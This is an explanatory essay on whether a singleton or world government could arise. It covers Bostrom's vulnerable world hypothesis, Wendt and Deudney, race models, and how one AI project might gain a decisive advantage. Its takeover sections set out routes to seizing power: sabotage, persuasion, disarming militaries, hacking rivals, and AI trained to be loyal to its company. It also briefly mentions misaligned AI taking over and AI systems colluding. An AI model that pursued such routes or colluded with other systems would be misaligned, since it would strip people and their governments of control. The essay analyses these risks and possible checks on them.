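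The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people and states have a wide range of motives, including some destructive ones. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

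Civilisation could be vulnerable in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

| Source of danger | Illustration | Who causes the disaster | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | A few malicious people | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| Powerful actors gain by striking | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | States | An authority that can restrain states |
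| Small harms add up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Very many people, each doing a little damage | An authority that can make every state do its part |
| A hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | People who reasonably believe it is safe | More caution, if it comes in time |

A race to build superintelligence could be an example of the second row. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take bigger risks.

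Bostrom then considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. The first is to stop all technological development, which would be close to impossible and itself a catastrophe. Slowing particular dangerous technologies is sensible but leaves other dangerous ones. The second is to change people's motives, which does little when a handful of people can cause the disaster. The remaining two are much better policing and much stronger global governance. Some dangers would require both. If one person with an engineered virus could kill billions, a single country with lax policing would put everyone at risk.

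The policing could be extremely intrusive. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball before building such a system might be too late, because the system would take years to set up, international agreements can take decades, and the warning could be as short as hours or days. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", where a future ruler only has to switch it on. Technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use, might reduce this risk.

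Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, and he offers no overall verdict on surveillance or global governance. His argument calls for the ability to prevent the very worst disasters, which does not require a singleton. In theory, a dominant superpower that could impose a solution in an emergency would be enough, even if it left other countries alone the rest of the time.

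The hypothesis also sets a low threshold for devastation. Civilisation might recover from losing 15 percent of its population, terrible as that would be, but it might never escape a global tyranny. An argument for a singleton on these grounds has to show that it would prevent more harm than it would risk causing, and the hypothesis addresses only the harm a singleton might prevent.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, offers two additions to Bostrom's proposals. The first is to map the space of possible technologies. He argues that inventions are not random draws, because each builds on earlier ones, so researchers could identify dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Bostrom partly anticipates this by recommending that we delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A map would help most with unexpected dangers. It would help less with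 an arms race, in which states know that a weapon is dangerous but build it because they fear that their rivals will.

Ćirković also suggests that totalitarian rule and ideology may produce many people who want to destroy civilisation, in which case a surveillance state might create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. This "Ye Wenjie effect" is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković supports the idea with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarian ideology, so we have little idea how large the effect is.

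Bostrom's analysis suggests that the number of potential attackers may matter less than one would expect. We don't know whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of potential attackers is a small change relative to that range, and Bostrom estimates that it would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Doubling their number might likewise not raise the risk very much. This weakens both the case for deradicalisation as a solution and the objection that surveillance would defeat its own purpose.

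### Will a singleton form anyway?

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 Bostrom thought this more likely than not, for several reasons. Societies have tended to organise on larger and larger scales, some new technologies would make global control easier, and a great catastrophe could create public support for it, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. A large enough lead in AI could also produce a singleton without anyone else's consent.

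Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 states when Wendt was writing. But this decline is weak evidence about when, or whether, the number will reach one. The number halved roughly every 260 years on average, and at that rate it would take about another two thousand years to get down to a single state. The number of states also rose during the twentieth century as colonies became independent.

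Another reason not to extrapolate the trend is that communities have often merged to defend themselves against outsiders or compete with them, and the final merger would have no outsiders to motivate it. Bostrom's version of the trend also includes multinational organisations and regional alliances, which show that people can cooperate on a larger scale without a supreme authority. The trend is therefore stronger evidence for a more integrated world than for a singleton.

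Technology could also help or hinder a singleton. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, communications and AI could all help an authority gain and keep control. But Bostrom himself notes that, as more of life and the economy moves online, encryption may make it harder to form a singleton that depends on strong central control.

Bostrom's later paper weakens this counterexample. In the High-tech Panopticon, the authorities would not need to break any codes, because the cameras everyone wore could show what people typed and what appeared on their screens. However, someone would first have to make everyone on Earth wear the cameras, which already takes a great deal of power. Encryption might therefore help prevent such a regime from arising but do little to bring it down. Cryptographic safeguards could also make a singleton safer by stopping any one official from using the surveillance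 system alone.

### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Wendt proposes a mechanism that drives the trend, rather than simply extending it. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He argues that people want physical security, but that individuals and groups also want others to recognise them as having rights. They will sometimes risk their lives for this recognition, so any order that denies it to some of them is unstable in the long run. Meanwhile, military competition keeps making weapons more destructive, which makes the resulting conflicts harder to tolerate.

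In theory, this pushes the world through five stages:

1. States treat each other as enemies with no rights. They either conquer each other or wear each other out until they agree to mutual recognition.
2. States accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. Their citizens grow less willing to die in them.
3. States settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help a victim if an aggressor appears.
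4. States promise to defend each other, but any of them can still withdraw and rearm.
5. A world state makes the obligation to respect others enforceable.

Wendt allows that the world can slip back temporarily or skip stages, and by "inevitable" he means that it will happen unless something like an asteroid or a plague intervenes. In 2003 he guessed that the process would take less than a century. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, changed the estimate to one or two centuries and added the moral argument that if power should answer to the people it affects, Iraqis should have had some say over the American decision to invade their country.

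Wendt's world state might leave taxes, education and culture to individual countries, which could even keep their own armies, provided they could not use them without authorisation. Such a state is a borderline case of a singleton under Bostrom's definition. A body that controlled all organised violence could probably take control of taxes too, so the limits on it would depend on its constitution and on whether anyone could enforce that constitution against it.

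The last step of the argument is the most doubtful, because the great powers have the most to lose from it. Wendt expects smaller states and terrorist groups to acquire weapons so destructive that the great powers will prefer to recognise everyone's rights and share authority. But the great powers might suppress the threat instead. Bostrom noted in 2019 that only nine states had nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and Wendt concedes that the limited spread of these weapons weakens the argument from technology for now.

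The theory is also hard to test because Wendt allows for temporary reversals, so a new war or a wave of secessions would not refute it. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon and Wendt (2005) debated whether the theory leaves enough room for human agency. Shannon argued that a world state is not inevitable, while Wendt holds that people can choose how and how quickly it forms, but not whether it does.

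Wendt and Bostrom disagree about whether a tyranny established by world conquest could last forever. Wendt thinks the victims would eventually break away or win equal rights, so a despotic world state could not be the final stage. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control could be permanently stable. Wendt accepts that coercion and upbringing can sustain unequal societies for long periods. If new technology could make those periods indefinite, the process he describes might stop at tyranny.

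### Deudney's third option

The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that modern weapons make a world of unrestrained sovereign states too dangerous, and Wendt relies on his work for this point. But in *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argues that unrestrained neighbours (anarchy) and unrestrained rulers (hierarchy) both threaten people's security. Instead of a state with a monopoly on force, he proposes "negarchy", a system of binding mutual restraints that guards against both threats.

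His main historical example is the United States before the Civil War. The states gave up the right to their own foreign policies and submitted to common institutions, but they kept their own militias. The constitution also divided the union's powers so that no one could easily take control of all of them. At the global level, the same approach would favour arms control with strict inspections over a world army.

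This goes further than Kant's federation, which had no power to coerce its members, and it avoids giving one party all the weapons. Whether it would be a singleton depends on how strong the restraints on its members are. If members could leave and rearm, there would still be several independent powers, and Wendt's objection to collective security would apply. If the union could always stop them, it would have at least the first of a singleton's powers, even if it carefully divided authority internally. The early United States left open whether states could leave, and it took a war to settle the question after eleven tried to.

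## Could one AI project gain control of the world?

A singleton could come about through a treaty or a war, but it might also grow out of a single AI project that never set out to rule anyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research group, describes how this could happen in four steps:

1. The project sets its AI's goals. Someone has to decide which principles the first AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, including the power to change the principles. The board would then control the AGI and also the systems that the AGI goes on to build. This assumes that alignment works and keeps working as each generation of AI builds the next.
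2. The AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. For this, the intelligence explosion must be fast and must last long enough. It must also happen mostly inside the project, without help from outsiders who could refuse it.
3. The project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate over 99 percent of the economy, build an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or use sabotage or persuasion to keep others from building superintelligence. This assumes that the project can turn intelligence into physical and political power before anyone steps in.
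4. The project becomes a de facto world government, because it alone determines what happens next. It could hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could make it do so. This assumes that the project keeps its advantage.

Nobody has to want world power until the last step. A board could reach the third step simply because it wants an obedient AI, fast research and a lead over its competitors. To keep that lead, however, the project has to stop others from catching up. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives several reasons why human organisations might hold back, including uncertainty about the outcome and disagreement among their members. He suggests that a superintelligent AI with its own goals would have fewer reasons to hold back.

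Forethought does not say that this is the most likely future. Bottlenecks might slow AI down while competitors catch up, misaligned AI might take over, or countries might agree on a sensible joint response. The note considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely but holds that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated one would be. The evidence does not rule out an explosion that is extreme in all three respects. This is a good reason to prepare for a world government of this kind, but it gives little idea of how probable one is.

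### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

The argument depends heavily on how far ahead the leading project is. Cotra (2026) points out in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Their products are fairly interchangeable, so a lead of this size has not given any of them much power over the others. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with such a lead when AI matches human AI researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

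Suppose AI capability doubles every T months and a rival reaches each level L months after the leader. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as capable as the rival, because capability doubles L/T times in L months.

| Time for capability to double | Ratio with a 1-month lead | Ratio with a 3-month lead | Ratio with a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
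| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 512 |

A project with a three-month lead is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capabilities double every year, and 8 times as capable if they double every month.

The formula treats capability as a single number, although an AI system can be excellent at programming and poor at something else. It also assumes a constant pace, whereas in an explosion the pace would keep rising. The ratio would then depend on how many doublings the leader completed in the last L months. If successive doublings took 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, the ratio for a rival three months behind would be about 1.2 at the end of the first doubling and 4.8 at the end of the fifth.

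The lead might also change, growing if the leader could buy more chips or sabotage its rival, and shrinking if the rival copied its methods. A system that is eight times as capable by some measure does not give its owner eight times the military power, and we do not know what ratio would be decisive.

The lead in months still matters even when the ratio is large. With a three-month lead, the leader has each new capability to itself for only three months. It has to use the capability within that time, or stay so far ahead that the rival's version no longer matters. If progress levels off for three months, the rival catches up.

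### What could stop the leader?

Forethought considers a private company less likely to become a world government than a project run by one government or several. The company's own government starts with far more military and police power and can monitor the company. If the company is clearly becoming too powerful, the government can seize it or threaten to.

This check works only if officials realise in time what is happening. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Segal warns that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. Cotra describes two ways a company might then get round the state's superior force. The police and the military might come to rely entirely on the company's AI, which had been trained to be loyal to the company. Or the company could keep its best AI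 to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Both are more plausible if the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, is fast. In a slow takeoff, officials would have more time to notice the problem and find another supplier.

Governments already depend on AI companies to some extent. Segal recounts how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though American forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran at the time.

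Cotra proposes two rules to limit a company's power. One would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. An outside party would need to check that companies complied with both. The first rule would keep the leading company from having sole use of its best model but would do less to prevent dependence on that model.

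A government that takes over a company acquires its AI. Forethought expects that a leading private project would probably end up under government control anyway, through a hasty arrangement that excluded other countries. Using government takeover as a check on companies may therefore move the danger to the state, where an official could use the AI to stage a coup.

No higher authority can stop a government project, but other countries might. They could demand a copy of the model weights and threaten war, or threaten to withhold parts the leading country needs to make chips, if it refused. (A related idea is to threaten to sabotage the project itself.) Forethought thinks such threats are less likely to work against a coalition of governments, which would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer potential adversaries. By this reasoning, a coalition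 is the kind of project most likely to become a world government. Forethought still prefers a coalition, because its members could oppose any government among them that turned authoritarian.

The chip supply is a strong check only if the takeoff is slow. Chips that a project has already installed keep working after a supplier cuts it off, so a boycott mostly limits the project's growth. It would do little against an intelligence explosion that took three months on existing hardware, but a lot against one that took five years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports a finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the supply chain across democratic countries, which would make it harder for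 any one country to act alone.

Theft could wipe out a lead in software overnight, but a rival that stole the leader's newest weights would still need chips to run the model. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies, so its research would probably fall behind again. Theft is therefore most useful to rivals that already have plenty of hardware. If the leader published its weights, everyone would get the model, but those with plenty of hardware would still benefit most.

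Physical bottlenecks could also slow a project down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts faster progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Armies of robots need factories, metal and electricity. But hacking a rival's data centre or persuading its leaders requires much less, so a project might hold others back long before it could defeat them in battle. The paper also expects industry to expand explosively, in which case physical limits would only delay the leading project.

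### How concentrated is AI power in late 2026?

The gap between the leading companies is small. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes these two models as the top of the index. Google was close behind in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 166 for Gemini 4 Argon.

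Which model leads also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. Hong gave six models, including these two, real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, so a high score does not mean that a model can replace a worker.

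Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, as Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give different lags:

- On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points.
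- In cybersecurity, which is particularly relevant to sabotage, Mantell and Stewart reported a lag of six to seven months.
- Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data, but eight to ten months on private ones.

The gap between the United States and China is much larger in computing power than in models. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres has a capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus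 2 in Tennessee. China's domestic industry will find it hard to close the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the total computing power of the chips Huawei will produce at roughly 4 percent of Nvidia's.

China may have about a seventh as much computing power as the United States, but its best open-weight model is only three months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary, attributes this to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. In November 2026 the US government and American labs moved to block all three. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six. In an intelligence explosion, computing power would also limit how many AI researchers each side could run, so the gap in chips might matter more than it does now.

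These figures do not show whether one project would pull ahead of the others in an explosion. They cover only released models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The scores also cannot be used in the formula above, because a model that scores 174 is not 3 percent more capable than one that scores 169. Most importantly, companies have stayed close while humans were doing much of the research. A lab whose AI did nearly all of its research might pull ahead much faster, or the labs might automate their research at about the same time and stay just as close.

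### Is progress speeding up enough?

An 11-week study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found some evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. We also do not know how well the estimate applies to more complex work.

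Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. If Anthropic is right that the information would help them, secrecy helps preserve its lead, but it also makes it harder for others to see how large that lead is.

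Doubling the pace of progress would not by itself widen the leader's advantage much. If capability had been doubling every 12 months and now doubled every 6, a three-month lead would give the leader 1.4 times its rival's capability instead of 1.2 times. An eightfold advantage would require progress twelve times as fast as the original pace. It therefore matters more whether the acceleration compounds, with each improvement in AI making the next one come sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But this falls far short of showing that the process will continue until one company dominates.

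### Fast takeoffs, slow takeoffs and the number of powers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the likely length of the takeoff with the gaps between competitors in earlier technology races. The runner-up has typically been a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, and sent a person into space less than a month after the Soviet Union did.

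If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before any other starts. If it lasts years or decades, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time. If it lasts months, either outcome is possible. The current gap of a few months between leading companies fits Bostrom's historical range, so a takeoff would have to be quite short for the first project to complete it alone.

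The historical record covers only a few races, most of them between two superpowers. Spying helped the Soviet bomb project, and a modern lab might guard its secrets better or worse than wartime America did. The first country to launch a satellite could not use it to speed up later launches, but a leading AI project might be able to use its AI to speed up further research. If so, past lags suggest how far apart competitors may be at the start but are a poor guide to how that gap will change.

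One reason to expect a slower or more widely shared takeoff is that superintelligence would probably arrive in a world that already had capable AI. Developers would first build systems that could do half of AI research, then most of it, and would have strong commercial reasons to sell them. By the time one lab reached superintelligence, governments and other companies could be using slightly less capable systems to strengthen their defences and speed up their own research. This argument is weaker if labs keep their best models for internal use, because the rest of the world would then be defending itself with older ones.

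Recent years also show that AI progress can speed up without any company pulling far ahead. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has risen nearly twice as quickly in the past two years as in the two before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. All the main competitors learned to build these models, so the new method sped them all up. Something similar might happen with automated research, although a lab could more easily hide an improvement that it never sells.

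The need for computing power could also slow a takeoff. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and even a million brilliant ones would have to share the available chips. The amount of new computing capacity coming online doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, which is fast for industry but slow compared with the extreme explosions in the table above. If experiments are the main constraint, AI progress might not go much faster than the supply of chips allows, though the constraint would be much weaker if AI could find ways to learn far more from each experiment. The strength of this constraint matters more to the forecast than whether the leading company is two or four months ahead today.

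A slow takeoff would make it harder for one project to win by surprise, but would not guarantee a world with many powers. Segal warns that if building models still takes huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and AI can help build better AI, countries outside the United States and China may never catch up. A leader could also use its profits each year to buy more chips and attract the best researchers. In a takeoff lasting a decade, weaker competitors would have time to copy the leader's methods but might no longer be able to afford the hardware to use them.

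## What does competition among several AI powers do to safety and human control?

If no project gets far enough ahead to dominate the others, several companies or states will have very powerful AI at the same time. Competition among them could do harm even without war. During development, each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. Once they are using the AI, each has a reason to let it replace people, because a rival that does so may operate faster and at lower cost.

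### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

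Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ = 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them. If µ = 5, skipping precautions makes much less difference.

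Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now ε more likely to fail, an expected loss of ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en).

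If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, but its lead over the second team, Δ, limits how careful it can be. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level at least Δ lower. It would then get at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the share of the payoff a team loses when its rival wins. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

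| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster | Applies if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | µ < en |
| Only their own capability (x for the winner) | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | µ < en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, up to 1 | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | µ < e |

For larger µ, the probability of disaster is zero in the first row, (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] in the second, and 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] in the third. With µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities:

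| Teams and enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams both increase the risk here, and, less obviously, so does information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or their rivals' as well depends on the circumstances. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both.

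Extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The AI industry in late 2026 probably most resembles the case where all competitors know each other's capabilities, since published test scores show that the leading labs are close together. In that case the winner's safety level is proportional to its lead, so a near tie is most dangerous. But a lead large enough to let a company be careful might also be large enough to let it dominate everyone else.

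The percentages describe the model and are not forecasts. Every precaution in the model slows a team down, whereas in reality precautions may also attract customers who want a reliable product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this benefit, liability and coordination as reasons why competition does not always make technology less safe.

### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety), the first wins with probability exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)], where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m = 1 and a 98 percent chance if m = 20.

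Information affects safety differently when luck helps decide who wins the race. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless small leads are highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. They give the example of the American atomic bomb project, which the United States hurried partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

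Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, presumably because a rival would otherwise build it and expose them to much the same danger. Mergers can therefore help, though they also leave fewer companies to check each other.

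It is also easier for two countries to pause out of self-interest when each would lose less by coming second. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries can choose a moratorium, and the loser of a race that ends safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W has the same role as enmity in the 2013 model.

In the 2013 model, each competitor chooses its safety level only once, but real companies can watch each other and change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that can each permanently stop developing AI. Until both stop, further development could trigger a disaster that ends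 both firms' profits.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and the risk eventually becomes high enough, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit from getting ahead of a rival that stands still. A firm can safely stop there because it knows that the other will notice and stop as well. If the firms detect each other's decisions too slowly, both may keep going forever, and disaster is then certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be the kind that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can do harm, because a firm that can quickly detect its rival's decision may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Still faster detection solves this problem.

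*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, models an AI race in which two firms can slow down, pause and resume. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high, they keep to the pace of safety research without any government forcing them. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

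For example, suppose that racing together increases both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, that safety research advances half as fast as AI can, and that racing brings a constant risk of disaster. The model implies that both firms earn more by keeping to the pace of safety research if this risk exceeds about 10 percent a year. Because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, a 5 percent annual risk would not be enough to make them prefer this, though it would surely be enough for most other people. Restraint is also harder for the firms if they can hide their internal progress, since one could then build up a lead before its rival responded.

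Most of these models, including the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), have only two competitors. That model also assumes both sides learn to make AI safe at the same fixed rate, however much they spend on safety.

How competitors behave when they fall behind is particularly uncertain. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind in a risky technology does not use it until it catches up, provided that its rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. People in a laboratory seem less patient, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a similar race game, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han. In each round, a company moves either one step safely, at a cost,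 or one and a half steps unsafely. The race ends at random after at least five rounds, and the leader wins a prize. Each unsafe move increases the chance that the company loses everything, but its rival loses nothing, so the game tests how people risk their own winnings rather than everyone's lives.

Competition could also make AI safer, because independently designed systems could check one another and might collude less easily than copies of the same system. If each of three systems independently has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is aligned, but also a 49 percent chance that at least one is not. Whether three systems are safer than one depends on whether an aligned system could stop a misaligned one from doing serious damage.

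### Selection for whatever competes best

Competition would continue even if every developer avoided disaster, and Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that it might gradually eliminate everything people value. His argument starts with the point that uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double within days. Human populations grow slowly because children take years to grow up and people in rich countries want few of them.

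If the number of digital workers doubled every week while the economy doubled every year, after ten weeks there would be 1,024 times as many digital workers but only 14 percent more output. If they were most of the population at the start, average income would have fallen by nearly 99.9 percent. In practice, copying would slow down once an extra copy could barely earn what it cost to run. Income would then stay near subsistence, which for a digital worker is roughly that running cost. Humans who wanted the same jobs would have to accept similar pay, even if it did not cover their food.

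When incomes are this low, minds that are even slightly less efficient lose out. An upload that made time for music would lose to one that worked constantly, and an upload that did its own accounts might lose to one that hired a specialist program. Bostrom suggests that minds might end up doing nothing but drudgery, or might outsource one mental function after another until nobody was conscious. The second outcome could leave a rich, technologically advanced society with no one to enjoy the wealth.

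Art and play might survive if they helped digital minds advertise their abilities, as they may have done for our ancestors. Bostrom doubts this would be enough, because an auditor could probably check a digital mind's abilities with fewer resources.

Bostrom argues that we have no good reason to be confident these outcomes won't happen, though he does not predict them. If they are the default, he thinks only a singleton could prevent them. One country acting alone could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives, but this would reduce its output, and countries without such policies would outgrow it.

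This last step is open to doubt, because countries can survive for a very long time while being less productive than their neighbours if nobody conquers them. Bostrom considers a case in which minds that enjoy their lives survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He would still call this a disaster, because the other minds would use up resources, including those in space, that could have supported much better lives.

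The economist Robin Hanson took a more favourable view of a similar world in *The Age of Em* (2016). According to the summary in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the book describes uploads, or "ems", running an economy too fast for ordinary humans to compete in, with most ems being short-lived copies of a few very productive people. Hanson expects wages near subsistence but thinks most ems would find their lives worth living. They would not go hungry or fall ill, pleasant virtual surroundings would cost very little, and employers would mostly copy people who liked their work. Ordinary humans could live off their investments.

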